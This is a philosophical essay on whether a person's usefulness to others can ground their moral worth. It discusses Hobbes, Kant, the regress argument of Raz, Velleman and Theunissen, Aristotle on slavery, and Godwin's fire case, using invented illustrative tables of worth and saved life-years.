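# Can a person's usefulness to others ground their moral worth?

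## What it would mean for usefulness to ground a person's worth

A person's moral worth is the standing that gives their life and interests a claim on others. It is why a stranger's pain gives a passer-by some reason to help, and why nobody may kill a neighbour for convenience. Immanuel Kant used the same phrase for a quality of actions rather than of people. The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights ascribes an "inherent dignity" to all members of the human family, and many philosophers agree that everyone has this standing equally and nobody has to earn it. On other views, people matter because of what they do for others, or matter more the more they do.

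A hospital has one dose of a medicine and two patients who will die without it. One is a surgeon who will save other people's lives if she recovers. The other is a retired clerk who lives alone and whom nobody needs. Suppose three doctors all want to give the dose to the surgeon, each for a different reason.

One doctor believes that people matter morally because they are useful to others. This is the grounding claim, and on this view the clerk has no claim on the medicine. A second doctor believes that the clerk matters too, but that more useful people have more moral worth. This is the ranking claim. The third doctor believes that both patients have equal worth, and chooses the surgeon because more people will then live. She accepts the priority claim, that everyone has equal worth but usefulness may help decide whom to save or treat first. She is counting an indirect benefit, which is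 a benefit to third parties that comes from helping the patient.

All three claims favour giving the dose to the surgeon, so we have to change the case to see how they differ. Suppose the illness has ruined the surgeon's hands, and she would live but never operate again. A doctor who holds the priority claim then has no reason to prefer her and might as well toss a coin. Or suppose that nobody is dying, both patients have the same headache, and there is one aspirin. The headache would not keep the surgeon from her work, so the priority claim again gives no reason to favour her. The ranking claim still does, because it implies that the interests of a person with more worth weigh more, presumably outside the hospital as well. Finally, suppose both patients are hermits on whom nobody depends or ever will, and there is medicine for both. A doctor who holds the grounding claim cannot explain why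 either of them should get it.

Anyone who accepts the priority claim must therefore reject the other two. It starts from equal worth, which rules out ranking, and it extends that worth to people who are of no use, which rules out grounding. A person could also accept either the grounding claim or the ranking claim without the other. Someone who accepts only grounding could hold that being useful at all earns a person full standing, much as passing a driving test earns a full licence, so that the brilliant and the barely competent count equally. Someone who accepts only ranking could hold that people matter for their own sake and that usefulness adds to their worth.

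During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Canadian Medical Association and Pakistan's National Bioethics Committee recommended priority access to treatment for clinical staff. The British Medical Association extended the idea to people who maintain critical infrastructure, produce medication or do administrative work. According to *Systemising triage*, a comparison of such guidelines, these workers get priority because they can save others, not because their lives are judged worthier of protection. On that reading, the guidelines make only the priority claim. Ezekiel Emanuel and Govind Persad drew a similar distinction in a list of values for allocating scarce resources, reproduced in *Drug Shortage and Ethical Issues*. They list "equal moral concern" and "instrumental value" separately, and describe instrumental value as "not an independent value" but a means of realising the others. Reciprocity,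 which favours people who took on burdens in the past, also has its own entry. It would still give the surgeon with the ruined hands some preference, so it is a different reason from her future usefulness. Philosophers dispute whether any of these reasons is fair to the clerk.

### Kinds of value, and merit

Usefulness is a form of instrumental value, the value something has because it brings about something else of value. A bus ticket has instrumental value until the bus company closes. Final value is the value something has for its own sake, as the pleasure of a swim on a hot day plausibly does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* connects the two by asking why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good for their needs to be satisfied, perhaps because this pleases them. If we keep asking why, we eventually reach something that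 is just good, and its goodness accounts for the goodness of everything earlier in the chain.

Relational value consists in being good *for* someone or something. The encyclopedia gives the example of John, whose health is good for him even if he is a villain and the world would be better off with him ill in bed. Health is often useful too, but a person can think that being healthy is simply a good way to be, apart from anything it brings about. Relational value is easy to confuse with usefulness, and the confusion matters when the value is a person's. Theunissen argues in *The Value of Humanity* that all value, including the value of people, is a matter of benefiting someone. Walden, reviewing the book, notes the obvious worry that people would then be valuable only in so far as they are useful, which "seems like a poor foundation for morality". Theunissen answers that people are good for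 themselves, because they are able to lead flourishing lives. The hermit meets that condition. Theunissen also explores how daughters, teachers and friends benefit others, and a theory that relied on those relations alone would come much closer to grounding people's worth in their usefulness.

Philosophers once assumed that whatever has final value, or value for its own sake, has it because of what it is like in itself. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), describe how Christine Korsgaard, Shelly Kagan and others came to reject this. A well-known example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. Many people would now say that it is worth preserving for its own sake because of its past use. If this is right, the claim that usefulness grounds a person's worth has two versions. In the cruder one, people have only instrumental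 value. In the subtler one, people have final value, as the pen does, but because of what they do for others. Showing that people matter for their own sake refutes only the crude version. The hermits are still a problem for both.

Worth also differs from merit, which is what a person earns or displays, such as skill, virtue or contribution, and which comes in grades. The surgeon may be the best in the country, but if she starts drinking before operations, her colleagues will rightly lose their respect for her as a surgeon. When she falls ill, her pain still counts as much as it ever did. Stephen Darwall called the kind of respect she has lost "appraisal respect", a positive attitude towards someone for merits of character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* contrasts such attitudes with human dignity in the modern sense, an unearned worth or status that all humans share equally.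 Gregory Vlastos based a defence of equal human rights on this contrast between worth and merit. Some philosophers go further and say that standing does not come in amounts. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, prefers the phrase "status of humanity" and finds "value of humanity" somewhat misleading. On a view like Bader's, it is a mistake to think that one person can have more worth than another, as the ranking claim requires.

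### Hobbes on price and Kant on dignity

The classic statement that a person's worth lies in being useful to others is in the tenth chapter of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*. Hobbes defines the worth of a man as "his price", meaning what others would give for the use of his power. For Hobbes, worth is therefore not absolute and depends on someone else's need and judgment. An able general is worth much when war is near and little in peacetime, while a learned and honest judge is worth much in peace and less in war. Although people rate themselves as highly as they can, Hobbes holds that "not the seller, but the buyer determines the price".

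Price in this sense differs somewhat from usefulness. "Power" in the chapter covers whatever helps a person to get what seems good, including riches, good looks, friends and luck, so a rich man can have a high price without doing anybody much good. And because the buyer sets the price, usefulness counts only if buyers notice it. Hobbes says the sciences give their possessors little power because few people can recognise them. He calls mathematics the true mother of engines and fortifications, but says common opinion credits the craftsman, who is only the midwife.

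Hobbes seems to be describing how people esteem each other rather than what gives them a moral claim on each other, even in the sentence that sounds most like a moral theory, where he says that men's "true value is no more than it is esteemed by others". He goes straight on to honour, which he explains as the way people show the value they set on one another, and then says that honour does not depend on justice. The ancient Greeks honoured Jupiter for his adulteries and Mercury for his thefts because these were signs of power. Honour that a god can gain by a successful theft is hardly a measure of moral claims. Hobbes's use of "dignity" also fits this reading. He means by it the value that the state sets on a man through offices and titles, and the English word ordinarily meant rank at the time.

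Hobbes also located the true moral philosophy in the doctrine of the laws of nature rather than in his chapter on worth, though scholars still disagree about what kind of moral theory this makes it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*). Bejan (2022), in *Hobbes against hate speech*, draws attention to the eighth law, which forbids people to show hatred or contempt for one another, and the ninth, which requires every man to acknowledge others as his equals by nature. Bejan's account helps explain the chapter on worth. Each person wants his companions to value him as highly as he values himself. They seldom do, so he takes offence and tries to force them to value him more. On this reading, a man's price is a dangerous fact of social life, and the rule of equal acknowledgement is meant to contain the danger.

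The esteem reading seems the better one, and if it is right, Hobbes asserted neither the grounding claim nor the ranking claim. He only reported that people value each other by how useful they seem. If the moral reading were right, both claims would follow. The general would have strong claims on others in wartime and weak ones after the treaty, though nothing about the general had changed. A person whom no one wanted for anything would have no claims at all, and neither would a gifted person whose gifts went unrecognised.

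The classic statement of the opposing view is in Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant considers a realm of ends, an ideal community of rational beings who live under common laws and treat each other as ends. Everything in it has "either a price or a dignity". If a thing has a price, an equivalent can replace it. A thing with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Skill and industry in labour have a market price, and wit and a lively imagination have an affective price, because they please people's taste. Only morality, and humanity in so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity. Its worth does not lie in the advantage or utility it produces.

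By the test of equivalents, the surgeon's service to her patients has what Kant calls a price, because if she leaves and the hospital hires someone just as good, they lose nothing as patients. But her children would not regard the new surgeon as a replacement for her. Kant allows people to use the surgeon's skill, as long as they do not treat her *merely* as a means, that is, use her while giving no weight to her as someone who matters in herself. A patient who consults her and pays the bill is using her and doing nothing wrong.

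Kant can accept most of what Hobbes says, provided that Hobbes is talking about esteem. Bacin (2015), in *Kant's Idea of Human Dignity*, points out that Kant, in his later *Doctrine of Virtue*, grants that a human being can have an extrinsic value "for his usefulness" while insisting that the same human being, as a person, has a dignity. Bacin traces the contrast to the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf, for whom things have a price and persons have esteem. But people can rank above or below one another in Pufendorf's esteem, as well as equally, so denying that persons have a price does not show that they are equals. Kant's case for dignity has to include a further argument for their equality.

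### Which theories lean towards which claim

In its basic form, consequentialism holds that an action is right if no alternative would have better consequences. To judge consequences, consequentialists need something of final value, and they usually find it in the welfare of individuals, useful or not. Most of them therefore reject the grounding claim, because they think the clerk's recovery is good because it is good for the clerk. But the consequences of saving the surgeon include the lives of her future patients, and it would be odd for a consequentialist to ignore them, so consequentialists can readily accept some form of the priority claim. *Systemising triage* accordingly lists the preference for clinical staff under consequentialist principles. Contractualists hold that moral rules are those that one can justify to each person affected. Most of them, like Kantians, reject both the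 grounding and the ranking claims, but Kantians and contractualists are divided over the priority claim.

Contractarians come closest to the grounding claim. In their view, moral rules are those that self-interested people would agree to for mutual advantage. This approach descends from Hobbes, though more from his account of peace than from his chapter on price. In *Rational Choice and the Law*, a critique of the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, Hampton (1992) explains why usefulness matters so much in this view. If people can use reason only to work out how to get what they happen to want, another person can matter to me in two ways. I may love, like or admire her, which makes her one of my ends. Otherwise she has value for me only because some skill, talent or possession of hers can serve my interests. Few people have warm feelings towards all of humanity, so most strangers matter to them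 only for their usefulness, and their reason to follow moral rules towards those strangers is that cooperation benefits them.

This does not yet show that usefulness grounds a person's worth. It explains why it is rational for me to accept rules that protect a stranger, and a contractarian may add that the rules, once in force, protect everyone they cover equally. Hampton doubts that usefulness can justify even that much. White slave owners in America thought their slaves very useful, which gave them reason not to kill or badly injure them, just as they had reason to look after a good draught horse. They did not think it gave them reason to grant the slaves property rights or respect. Hampton argues that both parties can gain without treating each other as equals, and that Coleman, in assuming that mutual gain requires equal treatment, relies on a moral belief in human equality that his theory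 of reason cannot supply. A contractarian who wants to do without that belief has to get from mutual gain to equal treatment through bargaining power, since people who can withhold their cooperation or make trouble can insist on terms.

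## The regress argument: whether usefulness can be the only source of worth

Suppose that strangers matter to me only because they can be useful to me, as in the contractarian view that Hampton criticised. Then I have to matter, since there is no point in being useful to someone who doesn't matter. If I matter only because I am useful to a third person, she has to matter too, and we can ask why she does. Many philosophers think this regress argument shows that usefulness cannot be the only source of people's worth.

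Walden compresses a version of the argument from Theunissen's *The Value of Humanity* into six steps, which go roughly like this:

1. Some things are good because they can be good for something else that has value.
2. Valuable things therefore form chains, in which the value of one thing depends on the value of the next.
3. Every such chain must end somewhere, or there is a vicious regress.
4. It must end with something for which other things are valuable, and whose own value does not depend on being good for anything else.
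5. Valuers meet both of these conditions.
6. So valuers can end the chains.

A valuer is a being that cares about things and pursues them. A regress is vicious if, however far we follow it, the value of the first item remains unexplained. Similarly, if everybody in a town lends only money they have borrowed from a neighbour, tracing the loans will never explain how there came to be any money.

The argument starts from the fairly safe premise that a thing gains no value from being useful for something bad or worthless. Theunissen (2023) points out in *Explaining the Value of Human Beings* that spreading misinformation about an election might help the white nationalist cause, but that this is no reason at all to do it, because the cause is pernicious. The same applies to people. A surgeon's skill in saving lives counts in her favour only if the people she saves matter. If they matter only because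 they can mend pipes or teach children, then the people with the pipes and the children have to matter too. Eventually there must be people, or something else, whose importance comes from something other than usefulness.

This counts against the cruder form of the grounding claim, on which people have only instrumental value. It counts almost as strongly against the subtler form, which gives people the kind of value that Lincoln's pen has. The pen is worth preserving only because emancipation mattered, and emancipation mattered because of the people it freed. If those people had mattered only as the pen does, because of some service to somebody else, we would then have to explain why that other person mattered.

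### From useful things to the people they are for

Even if a chain has to end, it need not end in a person. Perhaps the surgeon's work matters because her patients get to see their grandchildren grow up, and perhaps seeing them grow up is good in itself. Joseph Raz and David Velleman, the best-known recent defenders of the regress argument, extend the chain to the person, holding that what is good for a person matters only because the person does.

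Velleman (1999), in *A Right of Self-Termination?*, reached this conclusion through his experience of cancer. During a year of chemotherapy he went to speak at another university, where a philosopher holding a cigarette defended his right to choose to live and die smoking. Velleman was outraged. He thought first of the people his own cancer affected: his sons, wife, parents and brothers. But he came to think that this objection conceded too much, because it only added other people's gains and losses to the smoker's own. He had also felt insulted on his own behalf. If his death would matter only as a loss of benefits to himself or his family, then enough pleasure could make up for it, and the loss of Velleman himself would not count.

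His argument for this uses Stephen Darwall's analysis, on which what is good for a person is what it is rational to want for that person's sake. Wanting something for someone's sake means wanting it out of concern for them. So if nobody had reason to care about you, nobody would have reason to care about what is good for you. As Velleman puts it, "What's good for you wouldn't matter if you didn't matter." He finds the same pattern in self-hatred. People who have done something shameful sometimes stop caring whether their lives go well, because they feel they are no good.

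If your value consisted in being good for somebody, it would matter only as much as that person did, and we would have to go from one beneficiary to the next until we reached a value that was not relative to anyone's interests. Velleman adds that in practice the regress never starts, because we assume that every person already matters for his own sake. This seems a fair report of what most people assume, but the regress argument alone doesn't show that every person matters in this way, since one such person would be enough to end the regress.

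Raz gives a similar argument. If something is useful for an end, and its usefulness gives us a reason to act, the end must be valuable. He extends this to things that are good for people in their own right, such as friendship or music. Raz (2001) also says, in *Respecting people*, a chapter of *Value, Respect, and Attachment*, that our duty to respect people's lives does not vary in scope or strength with the value of what those lives contain, so the clerk's dull retirement would not weaken the duty. He allows one possible exception, since we may not owe murderers the same respect as others. Anyone who rejects the ranking claim would welcome this view of respect, but a person could accept the regress argument without it.

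Neither philosopher takes the argument directly from Kant. Theunissen calls its defenders "kantians" with a small k because she thinks Kant never made it. Christine Korsgaard gave another Kantian regress argument, which starts from the thought that choosing an end rationally commits us to the value of the one who chooses. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, she takes up the objection that whatever makes everything else valuable need not be valuable itself.

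### Must the chain end?

The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley doubted in 1965 that instrumental value has to rest on intrinsic value. His doubt has some force, because we can judge a medicine useful by its effects, and judge those effects by their further effects, without ever identifying something that is good in itself. Tanner (2007), in *Intrinsic Value and the Argument from Regress*, argues that the regress shows only that we cannot think about moral value without the idea of intrinsic value, not that intrinsic value exists.

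A little arithmetic helps here. The model that follows is an invented illustration and comes from none of these philosophers. Kant would have objected to it, because it treats a person's worth as an amount. Let each person's worth, w, have two parts. One part, v, is the worth they have in themselves. The rest comes from the people they help. For each of those people, we multiply that person's worth by c, the strength of the contribution:

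w = v + (the sum of c × the worth of each person they help)

A surgeon keeps a plumber alive, and the plumber keeps water running in the surgeon's operating theatre. If c is 0.5 in both directions and neither has any worth in themselves (v = 0), the surgeon's worth is half the plumber's and the plumber's is half the surgeon's. Each person's worth would then be a quarter of itself, which is possible only if both are worth 0. If v is 1 for both, each is worth 1 plus half of the other's worth, so both are worth 2.

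| Worth in oneself (v) | Contribution (c) | Surgeon's worth | Plumber's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for both | 0.5 each way | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for both | 0.5 each way | 2 | 2 |
| 0 for both | 1 each way | any number | the same number |
| 1 for both | 0.5, from the surgeon only | 1.5 | 1 |

As with the pair, everyone in a larger finite group has a worth of 0 if nobody has any worth in themselves and each person's contributions add up to less than 1. Otherwise the person with the most worth would have to be worth less than they are, which is impossible.

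With c at 1 and v at 0, the equations require only that the surgeon and the plumber be equal. Both could be worth 7, a million or nothing, and how much they help each other does not determine which. The same problem arises in an endless chain, where each generation matters only because it works for the next. If c is 1, all the generations could be worth 5, or all of them 0. If c is 0.5, each generation has to be worth twice as much as the one before, so the series 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on fits, but so does a series of zeros. Beardsley's doubt has some force, because an endless chain involves no contradiction. But usefulness alone does not determine whether the people in the chain have any worth, which is what the grounding claim was supposed to explain.

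In the last row of the table, both people matter in themselves and only the surgeon contributes, so her worth is 1.5 and the plumber's is 1. A person can therefore give up the grounding claim because of the regress and still accept the ranking claim, by adding usefulness to a worth that everybody already has. An egalitarian has to deny that contributions add to a person's worth, and treat the surgeon's usefulness as merit or as a reason to save her first. The regress argument doesn't support that denial, because it concerns only whether v can be 0 for everyone.

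### Theunissen's reply: good for oneself

In a 2018 article and again in *The Value of Humanity* (2020), Theunissen rejects the fourth step of the argument, and therefore its conclusion that people have a value independent of being good for anything. She holds that all value is relational, so a nourishing meal, a talk with a friend and a vocation are good because they benefit someone. She does not see how something could be good if it had no tendency to change anything for the better.

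Theunissen replies to the regress argument that a chain of value can end in a circle. Kraut (2020), in the review *The Value of Humanity, by L. Nandi Theunissen*, illustrates this with two people. A has value because she benefits B, and B has value because he benefits A. All the value here is relational, and the chain goes no further. Theunissen then applies the circle to a single person. A person is good for her own life, because she can lead it well, and a good life is good for the person who leads it.

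In her 2023 chapter, Theunissen considers stopping the regress with A and B by saying that people are valuable because they are good for one another. We are useful to others when we help them get things that are good for them. We are also good for them more directly when we are part of what makes their lives good, as friends, neighbours or relatives. She thinks this suggestion has much to recommend it, given how much people depend on one another. She rejects it because it would make a person's value depend on a role, or a potential role, in somebody else's life, and she thinks Kant was right that we should recognise people's value whatever part they play in ours.

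A defender of the grounding claim will not find this very persuasive, because the dependence that troubles Theunissen is exactly what the claim asserts. The regress does not help her either, because two friends who are good for each other end it just as well as one person who is good for herself. She has a better reply. If cooking dinner for a neighbour is valuable because eating is good for human beings, then cooking dinner for oneself is valuable too. A hermit who feeds himself, reads and keeps bees produces the same sorts of good as people who do these things for each other. Anyone who counts only benefits to others has to explain why a benefit should stop counting when the person who produced it is the one who receives it.

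So Theunissen grounds people's value in their being good for themselves. Human beings pursue some ends for their own sake, and these final ends shape the rest of what they do. A person devoted to philosophy, for example, may go to a conference on a Sunday morning instead of lying in bed. On her view, living well, for human beings, consists in pursuing suitable ends in the right way. The capacity to value things is therefore valuable because we flourish by using it.

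It sounds a little odd to say that I benefit my life and that my life then benefits me. O'Connell (2021), in *The Value of Humanity by Nandi Theunissen*, suggests reading the idea through Aristotle, for whom a living thing does well by engaging in the activities characteristic of its kind. On this reading, my life benefits me in the sense that to live it properly is to do well. O'Connell observes that this brings Theunissen quite close to Kant, since a Kantian could say that a person who wills rightly fares better just by doing so, even if nothing else goes well for her. Theunissen and the Kantian might then disagree about which activity is good for us rather than about whether our value is relational.

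### Walden's objections and what Theunissen withdrew

One of Walden's two main worries is that a circle of benefit may be worthless. He imagines a machine in which a plookplook keeps a bongbong from drying out, the bongbong lubricates a doodlidee, and so on, until we come to two parts that are good only for each other. The machine has the same structure as Theunissen's circle, and it could still be junk. As Walden puts it, "Water does not magically appear when we install the pipes." The surgeon and the plumber with a c of 1 and a v of 0 were in the same position.

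Theunissen's book deals with a related objection, that the value of what is good for a person must be borrowed from the value of that person. She answers that some things are good without borrowing value from a good, as aspirin is good because it prevents an evil. Walden replies that the objection can exclude things like aspirin and otherwise still stand. In correspondence, Theunissen suggested a more promising answer to him, that there may be something special about organisms, and about benefiting them, that supplies value without borrowing it from elsewhere. This seems right as far as it goes. It matters to a dog whether things go well for it, in a way that nothing matters to a doodlidee. But if so, something about organisms explains the value, rather than the circle itself.

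Walden also doubts whether a person and her life make a circle. When we talk about Wellington, we mean the man who won at Waterloo, which includes both his capacity for valuing and the life he led with it. If we count the two as one thing, its value may not depend on its being good for anything else. Theunissen would then have described an absolute value by naming its parts.

In 2023 Theunissen rejected a more basic premise, that people must have value if what is good for them is to matter. She had previously shared this premise with Raz and Velleman and disagreed only about what kind of value people have, but Walden remarked to her that this conceded rather a lot. Usefulness depends on something further, since a useful thing must be useful for something good. But when engaging with a work of art enriches someone, she thinks the enrichment completely explains why it is valuable, and we need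 no separate premise about the value of the person. She thinks the mistake was to assume that what is good for people in its own right depends on something further in the way that usefulness does.

She still thinks that people have value, but she now argues for it directly. To be valuable is to be able to benefit someone or something. People can do this, in particular by benefiting themselves, so they are valuable. This makes the regress argument weaker than Raz and Velleman hoped, because the chain of useful things has to end, but it can end with someone being well fed or consoled, without a further step to that person's worth. I think even this weaker argument is enough to defeat the idea that only usefulness to others counts, because the hermit can be well fed and consoled too.

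Some people enjoy seeing others oppressed, and on the new position Theunissen would have to count this enjoyment as valuable if it were good for them. She denies that it is good for them, which commits her to the ancient and disputed view that living well includes being fair and kind. She supports this view with the example of a relative who gets in touch only when he needs something and asks after your health without much interest in the answer. We wish he would take a real interest, partly for his own sake, because a person who values others only for what he can get from them misses the pleasure of friendship.

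Walden's other main worry is that the value Theunissen finds in people gives others reasons that are too weak. Motor oil is valuable because it lubricates engines, so I have a reason not to spoil it. But if I need a primer for my fence, I may have a better reason to paint the fence with it. On Theunissen's view, I likewise have a reason to protect my neighbour's capacity to live well, and Walden asks why that reason could not be outweighed by my wish to win a Halloween contest by decorating my house with the neighbour's bones. Following Raz, Theunissen answers that it is wrong to destroy a valuable thing in disregard of what it is for, so even smashing a good chair for amusement is wrong. Walden thinks smashing the chair is merely wasteful, unless it belongs to someone else. He thinks killing the neighbour is wrong because the neighbour can make binding claims on us.

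Theunissen's 2023 chapter explains more fully why one person's good gives reasons to another. Thomas Nagel had argued that everyone has a reason to want a stranger's pain to stop, but that a man's ambition to climb Kilimanjaro gives reasons only to him. Theunissen argues that the ambition gives reasons to others too. Anyone can see that climbing a mountain takes skill, trust and knowledge, and that it is a good way for a human being to spend time, so anyone has some reason to support it. This explains why the clerk's life gives the rest of us any reasons, but it does not show that those reasons are strong enough not to be outweighed by the surgeon's usefulness, so Walden's objection on that point remains unanswered.

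Kraut objects that we can have reason to help an animal without first establishing that it has value. If one is trapped under a fallen tree in terrible pain and I can easily lift the tree, its suffering is reason enough. He also notes that Theunissen's account, by her own admission, does not extend to people in an irreversible coma or with profound disabilities, although benefiting someone who cannot benefit himself or others is not pointless.

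### Chains that end in a few people

More recent work has turned to whether anything is good without being good for someone. In *Against the Fundamentality of GOOD*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Theunissen argues against Raz, Nagel and Susan Wolf, who hold that reading an excellent novel is good for you because the novel is good. She replies that readers respond to particular qualities, such as tenderness or restraint, and that excellence is itself a kind of benefit. If her opponents are right, some chains of usefulness could end in great works instead of people, and people might then matter for what they add to art or science. In *Rethinking the Value of Humanity*, a review of the essay collection that contains Theunissen's 2023 chapter, MacLean (2025) imagines aliens who are about to wipe out humanity but promise to preserve its best accomplishments. He says we might feel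 somewhat consoled, and also sad that the human connection to those things would be lost.

A chain could also end in a few people whom everyone else serves. Suppose an emperor has a v of 1, while his cook and a boy who helps the cook each have a v of 0. If the cook contributes 0.5 to the emperor and the boy contributes 0.5 to the cook, the cook is worth 0.5 and the boy 0.25. If the cook goes blind and can no longer work, both are worth 0. The regress argument does not rule out this arrangement, because every chain ends, even though the grounding claim is true of everyone except the emperor.

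Aristotle's account of slavery in the first book of the *Politics* comes close to this. He calls a slave a living tool who belongs wholly to his master. He thinks that some people are slaves by nature, because they can follow reason but cannot deliberate for themselves, and that slavery is good for them too. But in the third book he says that a master rules mainly for his own benefit and only incidentally for the slave's, since he cannot remain a master if the slave dies. The master's concern for the slave is then the same as that of Hampton's slave owner for his draught horse. Aristotle has no difficulty with the regress, because his chains of usefulness end in the good lives of free men.

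Aristotle does not quite hold that a slave matters only for his usefulness. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that a master cannot be friends with a slave as a slave, but can be friends with him as a human being. According to MacLean, Richard Bett finds in Aristotle "at least a glimmer of the idea that human beings as such are valuable", alongside a much more hierarchical view that some people have more value than others.

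Aristotle has to explain which feature makes free men the end of the chain. If it is the capacity for a good human life, he has to show that the people he calls natural slaves lack it, and his evidence is poor. He admits that nature often fails to give slaves and free men different bodies, and that some people become slaves merely because they lose a war. A slave who understands instructions, acts well and makes a friend is also doing much of what Aristotle thinks a good life consists of. If the feature is simply that things can go well or badly for someone, a slave has it as fully as his master.

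Friedrich Nietzsche presents the same structure as an ideal. In *Schopenhauer as Educator* (1874), he imagines a young person asking how an individual life can gain the highest value and the deepest meaning. He answers that it does so by being lived for the good of the rarest and most valuable people, not of the majority. He says that humanity's task is to produce great individuals, just as he thinks the goal of an animal or plant species lies in its highest specimens. John Rawls took this to mean that society should arrange itself for the sake of its greatest members. Stanley Cavell and James Conant disagreed. On their reading, the great individual shows the young person a higher self that she could become, and striving for it does not mean serving an elite.

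If Rawls is right, Nietzsche's great individuals play the same role as the emperor. But Nietzsche asks how a life gains value and meaning for the person living it, and someone could give her life meaning by serving a great composer without thinking that her own pain matters less than his. The essay supports the ranking claim only if one adds that people who do not serve greatness have weaker claims on others. One also has to explain what makes the composer matter in himself. If it is his talent, it is hard to see why talent should decide whose pain deserves attention.

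Raz considered a milder version of this view. Edward (2013), in *Joseph Raz on the Problem of the Amoralist*, explains that for Raz, being someone's friend involves caring how they fare apart from anything you gain, and so treating them as valuable in themselves. But Raz also imagines someone who truly cares about his friends and thinks they matter because they are all artists. This man does not value people for their usefulness to him, yet he still does not think that everyone matters. Raz could not find a reading of "people have value in themselves" that was both true and enough to separate this man from a moral person, and he settled on the weaker idea that each person potentially has such value. Edward replies that we would still need to give the man an argument for believing even that. The argument would have to show that people who are not artists also have what makes the artists matter.

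## Consequentialism: equal weight for each person, unequal value in effects

Consequentialists who care about welfare would tell the man who values only artists that his friends matter because their lives can go well or badly for them, and that the same is true of people who are not artists. But this does not settle whom to save when there is time to save only one person. In 1793 the English writer William Godwin drew a conclusion about such a case that many of his readers came to find monstrous.

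### Godwin's fire

Godwin was a former minister and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000), the founder of philosophical anarchism. In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* he imagines a palace on fire, with time to save either François Fénelon, the archbishop of Cambrai, who is about to write his novel *Telemachus*, or Fénelon's chambermaid. Godwin would save Fénelon, even if the chambermaid were Godwin's own wife or mother. He asks what magic the pronoun "my" contains that could overturn "the decisions of everlasting truth". *William Godwin* (2020), a chapter in *Mary Wollstonecraft in Context*, notes that the essayist Charles Lamb later called the case "the famous fire cause".

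Godwin gives two reasons for valuing Fénelon above his servant in the later version of his chapter *Of Justice*, which the Anarchy Archives reproduces. The first is that a man is worth more than a beast because his higher faculties make him capable of "a more refined and genuine happiness", and Godwin thinks the archbishop is worth more than his servant in the same way. The second is that *Telemachus* would cure thousands of readers of some error or vice, and each of them would then improve other people. For the same reasons, Godwin thinks the servant should have chosen to die. Godwin also thinks that he holds his own talents, strength and time in trust for mankind, and that a neighbour who needs ten pounds he can spare has a right to it, unless the money could do more good elsewhere.

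Godwin revised the book in 1795 and 1797. Allen (2007) points out in *Godwin, Fénelon, and the Disappearing Teacher* that the chambermaid became a valet and the mother became a father, but Fénelon was still the one saved.

Godwin's reason concerning Fénelon himself ranks people by their capacity for happiness, so a hermit with refined pleasures would outrank a busy ferryman. It resembles the ranking claim because Godwin says outright that one man has more worth than another. Robert Lamb, in *The Foundations of Godwinian Impartiality* (2006), instead takes this reason to be about desert. Godwin introduces the benefit to readers as "another ground of preference", and Lamb infers that the earlier ground cannot be about consequences. He also cites the next chapter, where Godwin writes that people's merits and virtues should determine how others treat them. On this reading Godwin comes close to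 ranking people by usefulness after all, since he thinks virtue consists in promoting the general good.

Lamb's inference does not necessarily follow, because a utilitarian can list the good that saving Fénelon does him separately from the good it does his readers, though both are consequences. Godwin's label for the earlier ground, a "private consideration", suits this simpler reading. He also wrote that "there is no such thing as desert", and that a murderer can no more help the murder than the dagger can. But he says a neighbour should be treated according to his "moral worth" and his importance to the general good, and "moral worth" sounds more like merit than a capacity for happiness. The text probably supports both readings because Godwin had not separated them.

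### The reply to Parr

For about four years the book brought Godwin mostly praise. Then British opinion hardened against the French Revolution and everyone associated with it. Godwin reported from memory that the lawyer James Mackintosh had told an audience that philosophers like Godwin would be as bloodthirsty in power as the worst men in France. In April 1800 Samuel Parr, a clergyman and friend of Godwin's, preached in London against "universal philanthropy". Parr warned that people could use it to hide their lack of feeling where others feel, and he considered it wrong even to raise the imaginary case of the fire.

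In *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon* (1801), Godwin admitted that he had slighted family affection. He now distinguished the motive of an action from the criterion for judging it virtuous. A father, he argued, should look after his child out of love, without constantly thinking about the general good. But his care is virtuous only so far as it promotes that good, and he must not love the child so much that he sacrifices a far more important public interest.

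Godwin then returned to the fire and supposed that a man saves the valet, who is his father. He said few people would blame the man severely, because the feeling that moved him leads to a thousand good actions. The good done by saving Fénelon also has to outweigh the damage to a valuable habit of affection, so the right choice may depend on how unequal the two lives are. Godwin denied that the man who saves Fénelon must be a cold calculator. He said that anyone who did it without loving Fénelon's excellence, and without being eager for the good of millions, would be "a monster".

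The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin (1756–1836)* suggests that these concessions could undermine the close connection between truth and justice in the original book. The second concession matters because it means that the general good may itself favour saving the father. But Godwin kept the general good as the test and gave no special moral weight to the valet being one's own father. Singer, Cannold and Kuhse (1995), in *William Godwin and the defence of impartialist ethics*, conclude that the modern debate about impartiality adds little to his exchange with his critics.

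### The two parts of the value of saving a life

A utilitarian today would divide up the value of saving someone much as Godwin did:

value of saving a person = that person's future welfare + the effects on everyone else's welfare

In the example of the surgeon and the clerk, one unit is a year of good life. Each of them would live another 20 years with the medicine. The surgeon would also save four people who would otherwise die, each of whom would live another 10 years. These numbers are invented. The hermit in the table is much younger than the others.

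| Who gets the medicine | Own years | Other people's years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon, if nobody could replace her | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Surgeon, if a colleague would save three of the four | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Surgeon with ruined hands | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Clerk | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Young hermit | 45 | 0 | 45 |

A year counts as 1 in this table no matter who lives it. This is what utilitarians mean by equal weight, and John Stuart Mill credited Jeremy Bentham with the slogan "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". The surgeon's total is three times the clerk's only because it includes her patients' years, which count the same as the clerk's. If a colleague could do most of her work, her advantage would shrink, and the hermit, who is no use to anyone, would have a higher total than hers.

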